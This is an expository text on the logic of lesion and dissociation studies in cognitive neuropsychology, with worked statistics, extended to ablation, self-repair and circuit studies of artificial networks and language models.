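The four abilities can be present or absent in 16 combinations. Separate routes allow all 16, but a central store allows only 10. With a central store, someone who can repeat spoken words and copy written ones must have both inputs, the store and both outputs working, and so must also be able to take dictation and read aloud. A single patient who can repeat and copy but cannot take dictation would therefore refute the central store, however many other patients fit it.

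Glymour concludes that Caramazza is right about the essential question, which is what combinations of abilities occur. But his proof assumes that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up, and researchers can never be sure that the next patient won't show a new one. Some questions also stay open whatever patients turn up. For example, no combination of lost abilities could distinguish one central store from two stores in a row that always handle the same information.

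### Replies in defence of groups

Caramazza's conclusion threatened a great deal of existing research. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary (1990), if the conclusion was true, studies of groups with Broca's aphasia and similar diagnoses were worthless as evidence for or against a model of cognition. The grant paid for work on "bootstrapping", an account of evidence that Glymour had developed and Jeffrey and Daniel Bub had used to argue against Caramazza in 1988.

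The Bubs objected that Caramazza's argument took too simple a view of testing, in which researchers deduce a prediction from a theory and check whether it comes true. In bootstrapping, researchers instead assume one part of a theory and use it with the data to work out an instance of another part, where different data could have counted against the theory. For example, if they assume that people read invented words by converting letters to sounds, they can infer from a patient's failure to read "blint" that this step is damaged. They can then use the patient's spelling to test a separate claim about whether spelling uses the same step.

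So it seems that no general rule excludes averages. An average can count as evidence if the assumed part of the theory gives good reason to think that the patients share a lesion. This condition is demanding, and Patients A and B would not meet it. The two sides may also have agreed more than they seemed to, because Caramazza told Glymour that he too regarded the field's inferences as bootstrapping.

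Robertson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, went further and argued that groups are the best way to study modularity. They also argued that researchers should test for reorganisation in the brain by comparing different populations with different methods, and that evidence about neural mechanisms belongs in cognitive neuropsychology. Reorganisation is hard to rule out with one patient. Strokes act suddenly and tumours slowly, so if both leave the same pattern of lost abilities, the pattern is less likely to come from the way one brain happened to adapt.

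Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, called the focus on groups versus single cases unprofitable and asked instead how researchers can best form abstractions that matter to cognitive theory. Fellows (2012), in a chapter on group studies in experimental neuropsychology, describes groups and case series as a way to find out how far an inference from one person generalises.

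Tim Shallice, whose work on single patients helped to revive the field around 1970, reviewed the dispute in 2015. He matched each of Caramazza's four assumptions with a pitfall for single-case studies. Two of these pitfalls also threaten case series and group studies, and he thought researchers could avoid the other two or test for them indirectly. He also listed four more pitfalls for case series or group studies. According to Fischer-Baum and Campana, one of his concerns was that the assumption of universality ignores important differences between people that existed before their injuries. Shallice still regarded single cases as a critical part of the field's methods, but wanted researchers to check the results of each kind of study against the others.

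### Many patients, one at a time

A case series is a compromise in which researchers give many patients the same tests, as in a group study, but report each patient individually. In the reading example, this would show two opposite problems, whereas the average showed a single mild problem.

Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, explain that some predictions can't be tested on one patient and need several. One model of speech production implied that patients who make more errors of meaning should also produce a higher proportion of real words when they get a word's sounds wrong. Nickels and Howard looked for this relationship across a series of patients and did not find it.

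A series can also show that apparent differences between patients are noise. Howard and colleagues tested whether matching words to pictures would help people with aphasia later name things they had previously failed to name. Their scores on these items afterwards ranged from 13% to 88%. A statistical test found no significant difference in the treatment's effect from person to person, even though the range of scores suggests that it works for some people and not for others. Someone who had studied only the patient at 13% or only the patient at 88% could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the treatment.

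But a correlation across a series can mislead too, and one patient may be enough to show this. Some researchers had proposed that people lose the ability to read invented words because of a more general problem with the sounds of language. In a series of patients with reading problems, the two difficulties went together. Then Howard and Nickels tested two men, M.M.G. and H.B., who were both poor at tasks such as picking out the first sound of a spoken invented word. M.M.G. read invented words badly, as the theory predicted, but H.B. read them with normal speed and accuracy. The original series could not have included H.B., because its researchers had chosen people who read badly.

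Nickels and colleagues advise against giving extra tests to find out what is unusual about a patient only when that patient doesn't fit the theory. The tests may turn up an oddity that seems to explain the exception, but patients who fit the theory may have it too, and nobody will know unless everyone takes the same extra tests.

A drawback of case series is that each patient usually gets less attention. Medina and Fischer-Baum note that a thorough study of one patient often takes months or years, with experiments designed for that person alone, and that another stroke can end the study early.

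### People differ, and brains recover

Medina and Fischer-Baum consider the assumptions still valid and cite a 2017 review in which Max Coltheart judged all four defensible. The main objections are to universality, because healthy people differ, and to transparency, because brains change after injury.

Bartolomeo and colleagues give an example of how healthy people differ. Most people who try to mark the middle of a horizontal line err slightly to the left. In brain scans, a larger leftward error went with a larger bundle of fibres on the right side of the brain, and three people who erred to the right had the larger bundle on the left. This variation makes it risky to generalise about brain anatomy from one patient. It matters less for Caramazza's version of universality, which excludes only differences in kind. The three people may have had the same attention system as everyone else, with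 a different balance between its sides.

Learning can create bigger differences. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe how a region on the left side of the brain becomes specialised for words as people learn to read, and some of the response to faces shifts to the right side. Someone who never learned to read cannot have the same reading system as someone who did, so universality can hold at most among people with a similar education. Even those people may use different methods on the same task. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a published lecture on short-term remembering, suggests that healthy volunteers may vary more in how they perform tasks than researchers usually allow for.

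Caramazza foresaw the objection from recovery. He wrote in 1984 that if the surviving components reorganised themselves, studying patients would be irrelevant to normal cognition. Brains do change. After damage to the word region on the left, for example, patients often show extra activity in the matching region on the right when they read.

Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that a change in the brain need not change the mind's architecture. The right side of the brain may always have had a weak reading route of its own, which healthy people seldom need. Or the lost function may have moved to the right side and still work in the same way, whether or not the move impairs what that region did before. Transparency fails only if the patient now reads by a process that no healthy person uses.

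The activity alone does not show which of these has happened, or even whether it helps. In one study of people with aphasia, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt right-sided areas that were active during language tasks, and the patients' speech improved. But when patients who have partly recovered have a second stroke on the right, they lose much of the language they had regained, so the right side seems to have been helping, at least in those patients.

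Some evidence supports the transparency assumption for particular abilities. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, a study of the patient J.B., concludes that the logic of subtraction works for the short-term storage of speech sounds but leaves open whether it works for other abilities.

Kosslyn and Intriligator think that transparency is "patently false", and their example does not require any reorganisation. R.V., a man with damage in the left frontal lobe, had to judge whether two shapes made of filled squares in a grid were the same. Unlike healthy people, he took longer when the shapes had more squares, which suggests a damaged ability to take in visual detail. But this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the grid lines, and it didn't return when they covered the shapes with random noise.

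Kosslyn and Intriligator explain this as a race between two processes. People can recognise a shape as a whole, or they can register the location of each filled square, which takes longer and is only possible with a grid. Healthy people recognise the whole shape first. R.V.'s injury had slowed that process so much that the other one finished sooner. If this explanation is right, his strange results came mostly from an intact process that healthy people have but do not normally rely on for this task.

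Medina and Fischer-Baum describe a patient, B.L., who is harder to reconcile with transparency. He could not see in the upper left of his visual field, and objects just below the blind area looked stretched. His primary visual cortex was intact, but a stroke had cut off part of its input. Scans showed that things he saw in the lower left activated all of this region on the right side of his brain, whereas in healthy people they activate only the upper part. Healthy tissue seems to have responded to the wrong part of the scene, so the stretching was probably not just the result of a missing piece.

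Defenders of the assumptions often appeal to results. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that if damaged brains generally developed new ways of thinking, conclusions from patients would not agree so often with evidence from other methods. Kosslyn and Intriligator reply that studies of patients have produced very few insights on their own. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, also worries about circularity, because behaviour reveals components only to someone who already accepts the assumptions. Agreement with independent methods is some evidence for the assumptions, but only for the abilities where researchers have found it, so it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a new patient with a new kind of deficit.

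### Disabling part of a network

Ablating a component of a language model leaves all the other weights unchanged, so the damaged model is the original with one local change, as transparency assumes. But the remaining components receive different inputs, and they may respond in ways that play no part in the model's normal operation.

Suppose an attention head contributes +2 to some quantity on half of prompts and −2 on the other half. If a researcher sets its output to zero, later layers receive a value they were never trained on. Using the head's average output has the same problem, because the average is also zero. It matches none of the head's real outputs, just as the 75% average described neither of the two readers.

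If the model then fails, later layers may have been disrupted by the strange input rather than by the loss of the head's information. Kosslyn and Intriligator similarly point out that a brain injury can send spurious signals to distant healthy tissue. Activation patching reduces this problem by using a value that the component produced on another prompt, although that value may not fit with the rest of the model's activity. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different ways of altering the prompt could lead to different conclusions about which components were important.

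Unfamiliar inputs can make a component look more important than it is, while compensation by later layers, called self-repair, can make it look less important. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an early example of self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a few heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously done little took over.

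McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*. They disabled whole attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, and found that a later attention layer often compensated. Some late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the score of the model's top-ranked answer, also reduced it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backups, which means dropout can't explain the compensation.

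A little arithmetic shows why this matters for worked examples. The change in an answer's score after an ablation is

change = −(direct contribution of the component) + (extra contribution from later components).

If a head normally adds 2 points to the right answer's score, and later components add 1.5 points more than usual when the head is removed, the score falls by only half a point. A researcher who judged the head by that drop would underestimate its direct contribution by a factor of four.

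Self-repair can happen without a backup. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers are about to copy it from the text. If researchers disable the earlier components that do the copying, this head stops lowering the word's score, so some of the lost score returns. They attributed 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

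Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, went beyond narrow tasks by ablating individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They found self-repair throughout, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect. So a researcher who ablates a head on one prompt cannot correct for self-repair by a fixed amount.

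### How networks compare with patients

Self-repair resembles recovery from a stroke, but the network learns nothing new. A brain can change its connections over weeks or years. A network with fixed weights compensates during the same run in which a researcher disables the component, so whatever takes over must already have been present in the weights. Of the possibilities that Fischer-Baum and Campana describe, the closest to self-repair is the weak reading route on the right side of the brain. The race in R.V.'s case is also a good analogy, and neither requires a new architecture.

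Self-repair therefore does not violate transparency as Caramazza defines it. It does undermine a simpler inference that people often make along with transparency, that a component whose loss makes little difference must normally do little. Continuing to train a model after damaging it would be a closer parallel to neural plasticity. In 2005, Stephen Welbourne and Matthew Lambon Ralph did something like this with a small network that reads single words, to study recovery after brain damage.

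Researchers who study networks can also check for problems that clinicians mostly have to guess at. H.M.'s doctors never gave him Milner's tests before his operation, but anyone with a model's weights can run the same prompt through the damaged model and the original. If researchers suspect that a second head has compensated for the one they disabled, they can disable both. Clinicians can observe the equivalent only when a patient has a second stroke. Researchers can also restore the first head and disable only the second, whereas B.L.'s doctors could never reconnect his visual cortex to see whether the stretching went away.

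This also weakens Caramazza and McCloskey's case against averaging. They objected that nobody knows in advance what each patient has lost, but a researcher can give a model exactly the same ablation on a thousand prompts. The model may still process those prompts differently, so the average might not describe any of them. The researcher also knows exactly which head is missing, but the *L*(*i*) in Caramazza's reasoning is a functional lesion, not a physical one. Working out what the head did still depends on interpreting how the model behaves without it.

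## What a dissociation can show

Researchers try to work out what a damaged part normally does by comparing the tasks that got worse with the tasks that did not. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about how much this comparison proves, and much of the argument is about whether the results could be explained without separate parts.

People with damage towards the back of the left parietal lobe often have trouble assembling the parts of a chair, telling left from right, subtracting 6 from 11 and understanding phrases such as "the father's brother". Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, attributes all of these problems to the loss of one operation, spatial reasoning. That may be right, but the problems would also occur together if the brain handled these tasks with separate mechanisms that lie side by side, because a stroke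 can easily damage both. Neuropsychologists therefore usually give more weight to dissociations, in which damage impairs one task and spares another, or impairs it much less.

### One task may just be harder

A single dissociation can occur even when both tasks depend on the same system. Tim Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read. Similarly, someone with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, although both depend on the knee. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. Both tasks draw on the same resource, damage has reduced the supply, and one task needs more of it than the other.

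H.M.'s memory loss was open to a similar explanation, even though he could repeat six digits in order. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory requires everything that short-term memory requires, and more. On this theory, H.M. had lost only something that long-term memory requires and short-term memory does not.

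The theory also implied that nobody could have poor short-term memory and normal long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington came across K.F., a man with a severe head injury. If he heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, but he learned new pairs of words as well as healthy people do. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that Shallice first told Warrington this was "theoretically impossible". They later published the case together, and theorists moved towards models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words.

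H.M. and K.F. together form a double dissociation. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 and required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that requirement because they were mainly interested in how the mind is organised, not in where the brain carries out each function.

### Two readers with opposite problems

The logic is easiest to follow with scores. P.W. and C.A.V. both had trouble reading after brain damage. Plaut and Shallice (1993) give these figures for the two men's reading of concrete words, such as "milk", and abstract words, such as "evidence":

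| | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| P.W. | 67% | 13% |
| C.A.V. | 36% | 55% |

P.W.'s scores on their own could be a resource artefact, because abstract words may be harder to read. But if difficulty were the only cause, C.A.V. should have found abstract words harder too, and he read "applause" and "inferior" but failed on "milk" and "tree".

Two patients can each do better on a different task even when one system supports both tasks. This can happen if performance on Task I survives mild damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily as the damage increases. A mildly injured patient might then score 95% on Task I and 70% on Task II, and a severely injured patient 5% and 20%. The clue that these patients differ only in how much damage they have is that the severely injured patient does worse than the other on both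 tasks.

Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. Let *r* be the amount of the resource that a patient has left, and let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the resulting scores on the two tasks. If a larger *r* never lowers either score, then for any two patients A and B,

*r*(A) ≥ *r*(B) implies *f*(*r*(A)) ≥ *f*(*r*(B)) and *g*(*r*(A)) ≥ *g*(*r*(B)).

If both tasks depended on a single resource, the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both. P.W. scored 31 points higher than C.A.V. on concrete words and 42 points lower on abstract ones. A difference in a single resource could not produce this crossover, whichever task is harder. The scores come from separate studies, published in 1977 and 1981, so the comparison assumes that their word lists were roughly equal in difficulty.

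### How big a gap is big enough?

Shallice also graded dissociations by how clear they are. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs one task at a normal level and the other well below it. In a strong dissociation, neither score is normal, but one is much better than the other. In a trend dissociation, the patient is only somewhat better at one task. P.W.'s dissociation looks strong. C.A.V.'s gap of 19 points could count as either strong or a trend under Shallice's wording.

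John Crawford and colleagues replaced such judgements with statistical tests. Under their 2003 definitions, a patient with a classical dissociation has a significant deficit on one task, no significant deficit on the other, and a significant difference between the two. A patient with a strong dissociation has significant deficits on both tasks and a significant difference between them. A double dissociation requires two patients with dissociations in opposite directions.

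To test for a deficit, researchers compare the patient with healthy people, called controls. Many studies have only a handful of controls, so their average and spread are rough estimates of what healthy people in general would score. Crawford and David Howell's test from 1998 allows for this. If the patient scores *x*, and *n* controls have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* √((*n* + 1) / *n*)),

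which the researcher compares with a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root is there because the controls' mean is itself uncertain, and the *t* distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution, allows for the uncertainty in *s*.

Suppose a patient scores 30, and ten controls have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Then

*t* = (30 − 50) / (10 × √1.1) ≈ −1.91.

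With nine degrees of freedom, the one-tailed *p*-value is about 0.044, so an estimated 4.4% of healthy people would score this low. A researcher who treated the ten controls as the whole healthy population would place the patient exactly two standard deviations below the mean and get 0.023, about half the correct value. With five controls and the same mean and standard deviation, *p* would be about 0.071, and the patient would no longer count as having a deficit by the usual 5% standard.

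"No significant deficit" is weak evidence that an ability is intact. A researcher with too few controls could find a classical dissociation only because the test was too weak to detect the second deficit. D.F.'s grasping seemed spared but turned out not to be intact.

The choice of controls matters as much as their number. In *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020) used the test on South African patients with a rare genetic disease that resembles Huntington's. They matched controls to patients on age, years of education, type of school and other characteristics, because foreign norms can make healthy people from disadvantaged schools look impaired. They also had to drop a pegboard measure on which every control got the same score, because the formula divides by the controls' standard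 deviation, *s*, which was zero.

### The gap needs its own test

Testing each task separately can make a trivial gap look like a dissociation. Suppose the patient from the example scores 32 on a second task, where the ten controls again have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The *p*-value for that score is about 0.060, so by the 5% standard the patient is unimpaired on this task but impaired on the first, where the score was 30.

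A direct test of the difference also takes account of how closely the tasks go together in healthy people. Let *z*(1) and *z*(2) be the patient's distances from the controls' means, in standard deviations, and let *r* now stand for the correlation between the two tasks among controls. A simple version of the test, which Crawford and colleagues published in 1998 and improved in 2005, uses

*t* = (*z*(1) − *z*(2)) / √((2 − 2*r*)(*n* + 1) / *n*).

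If *r* is 0.5, the gap between 30 and 32 gives a *t* of about 0.19 in size, which is nowhere near significant.

A high correlation between the tasks can also make a moderate gap unusual. Suppose a patient scores 50 on one task and 38 on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, *t* is about 1.14, and gaps of this size are common in healthy people. If the correlation is 0.9, healthy people who do well on one task nearly always do well on the other, and the same gap gives a *t* of about 2.56, with a two-tailed *p* of about 0.03. This patient still has no dissociation under the 2003 definitions, because both scores are in the normal range, but something may well have caused the two abilities to diverge.

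Even a significant gap in performance can have a mundane cause, such as the bad days and unusual strategies that Nickels and colleagues mention. They want researchers to show that a dissociation is robust and replicable before building on it.

### What opposite deficits leave open

Teuber wrote that researchers needed a double dissociation for "conclusive proof". Others soon pointed out that it falls short of proof, even if the scores are beyond dispute. A crossover rules out a single resource of the kind Shallice described, but several other arrangements could produce the same pattern.

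Davies describes a system in which two components each contribute to two tasks. If Task I depends more on one component and Task II depends more on the other, partial damage to the first could mainly impair Task I, and partial damage to the second could mainly impair Task II. The system would have two components, as this double dissociation suggests, but neither would be dedicated to one task.

A double dissociation can occur in a system without distinct components. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind patches in different parts of their visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse pattern. This meets the definition of a double dissociation, yet the cells involved belong to one continuous map of the visual field.

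John Dunn and Kim Kirsner questioned the assumption that having more of a resource never makes performance worse. Suppose some process helps people read concrete words but interferes with abstract ones. Two patients who differed only in how much of this process they had left would show a crossover. In 1988 Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which scores on two tasks rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. A single process that always helps or always hinders a given task cannot produce both patterns.

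Healthy readers can provide the extra comparison for P.W. and C.A.V. They read both kinds of word better than either man, so both scores rise from patient to healthy reader, but from one patient to the other, one score rises and the other falls. One such process can't explain both patterns. The result still doesn't identify the different processes or establish whether each has its own component.

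Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone raised a different objection in 2001, that the reasoning is circular. Their main example was a well-known double dissociation in reading. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), illustrates it with the scores of two patients. K.T. read every regular word and every invented word correctly, but only 47% of irregular words. W.B. read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that readers have one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters to sounds.

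Most patients have other difficulties too. To find "pure" cases, researchers have to decide which extra difficulties disqualify a patient, and Van Orden and colleagues argued that this decision depends on a theory of which modules exist. Theorists with different lists of modules will reject different patients, and each can respond to a case that conflicts with their theory by asking for a purer one. Researchers are then relying partly on the assumption that there are modules when they select the evidence for modules.

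### Evidence without proof

Defenders of double dissociations mostly concede that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself. Alan Baddeley titled his 2003 contribution to the debate "Double dissociations: not magic, but still useful". Max Coltheart and Davies say that neuropsychologists infer the best explanation of a double dissociation, not the only possible one. Davies points out that reaction times have never proved a theory either, yet nobody writes papers complaining that they don't mean much.

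This is a good answer to the objection that other explanations are possible, but it only partly answers Van Orden and colleagues, because a comparison of theories is fair only if researchers did not use the favored theory to select the evidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which patients to include and by checking whether rival theories explain the patients whose deficits are less clear-cut.

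The long dispute over reading shows what such a comparison can achieve. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a single network, without separate routes for regular and irregular words, on 2,897 short words. It pronounced more than 97% of them correctly but was worse than people at pronouncing invented words. A 1996 successor largely fixed this. These networks seemed to make separate routes unnecessary.

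Single-route networks explain one side of the double dissociation well. When researchers damage one, it makes errors like K.T.'s, pronouncing irregular words as if they were regular. But Bullinaria could not reproduce W.B.'s pattern by damaging this kind of network. Seidenberg and McClelland's broader theory includes a second route through the meanings of words, and their colleagues came to rely on it to explain both reading disorders. The rival camps now agree that there are two routes but disagree about what each one does.

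In this dispute, W.B.'s dissociation was harder to explain than K.T.'s, and what each model could do when damaged mattered more than the fact that the two dissociations were opposites. Chater also cites W.B.'s type of deficit as a single dissociation that challenges some networks. He concludes that researchers should judge each piece of evidence on its merits instead of trusting double dissociations as a general principle.

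### A network with the same double dissociation

Researchers can test whether opposite deficits imply separate parts by damaging an artificial system whose organisation they know. Studying patients can't settle the question, because nobody knows for certain how their minds are organised.

Plaut and Shallice built a network that reads 40 words by way of their meanings. The words form 20 pairs, each made up of a concrete word and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". A word's spelling activates a small layer of intermediate units, which in turn activate some of 98 units that stand for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". A second small network then turns the meaning into a pronunciation.

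The units for meaning also exchange signals with ten "clean-up" units. If the spelling produces only an approximate meaning, this loop pulls it towards the exact meaning of a word the network has learned. No part of the network is reserved for concrete or abstract words. The two kinds differ only in how many features the researchers gave them, an average of 18.2 for a concrete word and 4.7 for an abstract one.

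After training, Plaut and Shallice removed randomly chosen connections from one place at a time. They repeated each kind of damage 50 times and averaged the results. Two of these experiments produced a crossover like that of P.W. and C.A.V.:

| Damage | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from spelling to the intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
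| 70% of connections from meaning to the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Their explanation is that concrete words have enough features to make good use of the clean-up loop, which can repair errors from a damaged spelling pathway. Abstract words have few features, so they make little use of the loop and depend more on the spelling pathway. Severe damage to the loop therefore harms performance on concrete words more. With milder damage to the loop, performance was about the same for both kinds of word.

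The double dissociation correctly indicated that the damage was in two parts of the network with different roles, but the names of the tasks described those roles poorly. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that one part handled concrete words and the other abstract words. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over this network is largely about whether to call the two parts modules.

In 1995, Plaut examined individual lesions to the network instead of averages, and the results are more worrying for single-case studies. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, damage to the spelling pathway mostly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly impaired concrete words, but random damage to either pathway sometimes did the opposite. Two lesions in the same pathway could therefore look like two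 patients with damage to different components.

Malharin and colleagues found something similar in a simpler network with only spelling units and meaning units. One set of connections links the spelling units to the meaning units, and another links the meaning units to each other. They trained ten versions of the network on 80 words, copied each one ten times, and randomly damaged every copy to get 100 simulated patients. When they removed connections between spelling and meaning, most of the simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage, from 10% to 80% of the connections, some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance only on concrete words.

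They counted any network that did worse on one kind of word as having a deficit for that kind, without requiring the gap to pass a test like Crawford's, so some of the opposite deficits may be too small to have impressed a clinician. Still, if damage varies at random, the most extreme cases will include some misleading ones. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network were just the two tails of a bell curve.

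When Plaut and Shallice wrote, C.A.V. was the only known patient with this type of reading disorder who did not find concrete words easier. He may have had severe damage to something like the clean-up loop, or his reading pattern may have been an extreme result of the same kind of damage that other patients had. We cannot tell which from his scores alone.

Such accidents are more common in small networks, where a single unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts as its own module, and removing it has erratic effects. Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations between regular and irregular items disappeared as the networks got larger, leaving only a single dissociation in which regular items survived damage better. He found that networks might need tens or hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task requires before these accidents stop. Plaut and Shallice's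 network had ten units in each intermediate layer.

Larger networks can still show a double dissociation without having modules. Bullinaria obtained one in such a network when he compared common irregular items with rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, and their relative importance depends on the type of damage. Researchers could mistake the resulting dissociation for evidence of separate systems for regular and irregular words, since irregular words tend to be the common ones in natural languages.

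### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a lesion study on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor from an early Atari games console, modelling each of its 3,510 transistors. Their three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

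Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. Some stopped only one game, so a researcher might mistakenly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

In clinical terms, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would form a perfect double dissociation. Disabling either transistor abolishes one behaviour and leaves the other intact, so neither a resource artefact nor a noisy score can explain the result. The transparency assumption also holds, because the simulated chip doesn't reorganise itself after damage.

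It would still be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong because only that game, of the three, needs it. Jonas and Kording explain that the transistors carry out parts of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and that none is specialised for a game. One game may happen to need an operation that another does not, and a fourth game could easily need the same transistor as Donkey Kong.

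The lesions correctly identify which transistors each game needs to start, but they don't show what those transistors do. "Runs Donkey Kong" is a bad description of their function because a game combines many operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. A lesion that stopped addition but spared other operations would have come much closer to showing what the damaged part does.

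## Dissociations found by disabling parts of language models

Jonas and Kording recorded only whether each game started. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues could also measure the steps between the question and the answer. Two of those steps could be disrupted separately, much as H.M. and K.F. had impairments in different kinds of memory.

### Two steps on one prompt

The researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which is a stronger intervention than ablating it to zero. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, which push the model towards naming a capital. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but barely affected the "Texas" features.

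On this prompt, either step can weaken while the other still works. This pattern fits the term "double dissociation", with steps in place of tasks and groups of features in place of brain regions, though Lindsey and colleagues do not call it that. It rules out two simple explanations. If inhibiting any group of features disrupted the model in general, both steps should have weakened each time. If one step were merely more fragile (a resource artefact), that step should have weakened more each time.

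Part of the result may have been inevitable, though. The researchers choose a layer and hold activity up to that layer at the values the intervention directly produces, so knock-on effects can appear only in later layers. Any effect on features before the chosen layer therefore has to agree with the attribution graph, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that such confirmation is trivial. Effects in later layers can differ from the graph's predictions, either because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the predicted effect or because an indirect path in the graph does not exist in the model.

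For this reason they give most weight to the model's actual answers. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, so it could still name a capital but had lost the right state. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, it produced words that were not capitals. This is only half of the opposite deficit, because the words would also have to show that the model still had Texas, for instance by naming something Texan.

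The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which guards against some of the circularity that Van Orden and colleagues criticized. But one prompt can't show what else the features do. The model might need its "say a capital" features for questions unrelated to capitals, just as Donkey Kong may share a transistor with a game that nobody tested.

### When one circuit does as much harm as another

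Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for dissociations between whole tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, an easy set of school science questions, and a hard set.

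For each task, the researchers started with what amounts to 1,000 rough worked examples. They paired each prompt with an altered version that had a different answer, and estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the right answer. To do this, they multiplied the change in a part's activity between the two prompts by the answer's sensitivity to that part, which is much faster than patching every part separately. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for that prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits.

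They did all this with two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, at two levels of detail. Coarse circuits, which they call "component-level", consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these components. Neuron circuits consist of individual MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

Two formulas carry most of the argument. Let *C*(*i*) be the circuit for prompt *i* and *S* the circuit for the task. Then

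reuse = average over prompts of |*S* ∩ *C*(*i*)| / |*C*(*i*)|,

where the vertical bars count parts and ∩ picks out the parts that the two circuits share. A prompt's coarse circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 24 parts, so if 21 of them also belong to the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 87.5%. If each prompt used a random 10% of the model, hardly any part would turn up in half of the circuits, and reuse would be close to zero.

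The other formula measures specificity. Let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task *A* loses when the researchers ablate the circuit for task *B*. The specificity gap for task *A* is

*D*(*A*, *A*) − average of *D*(*A*, *B*) over the other five tasks.

Suppose ablating addition's own circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, because ablating the other circuits does almost as much harm. Both drops are measured on the same task, so a task's difficulty alone cannot produce a gap. Shallice recommended the same kind of comparison for patients, though Li and Subramani do not make the connection. With only two tasks, a positive gap for both would be Shallice's crossover.

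The results, measured on 200 further prompts per task in the case of the gaps, were:

| | Coarse circuits | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The heads and blocks that matter for one addition problem mostly matter for the next one too, but they matter about as much for science questions. Neurons separate the two tasks far better, but very few of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appear in the circuits for even half of the other prompts. The contrast remained when the researchers replaced activity with an average value instead of zero.

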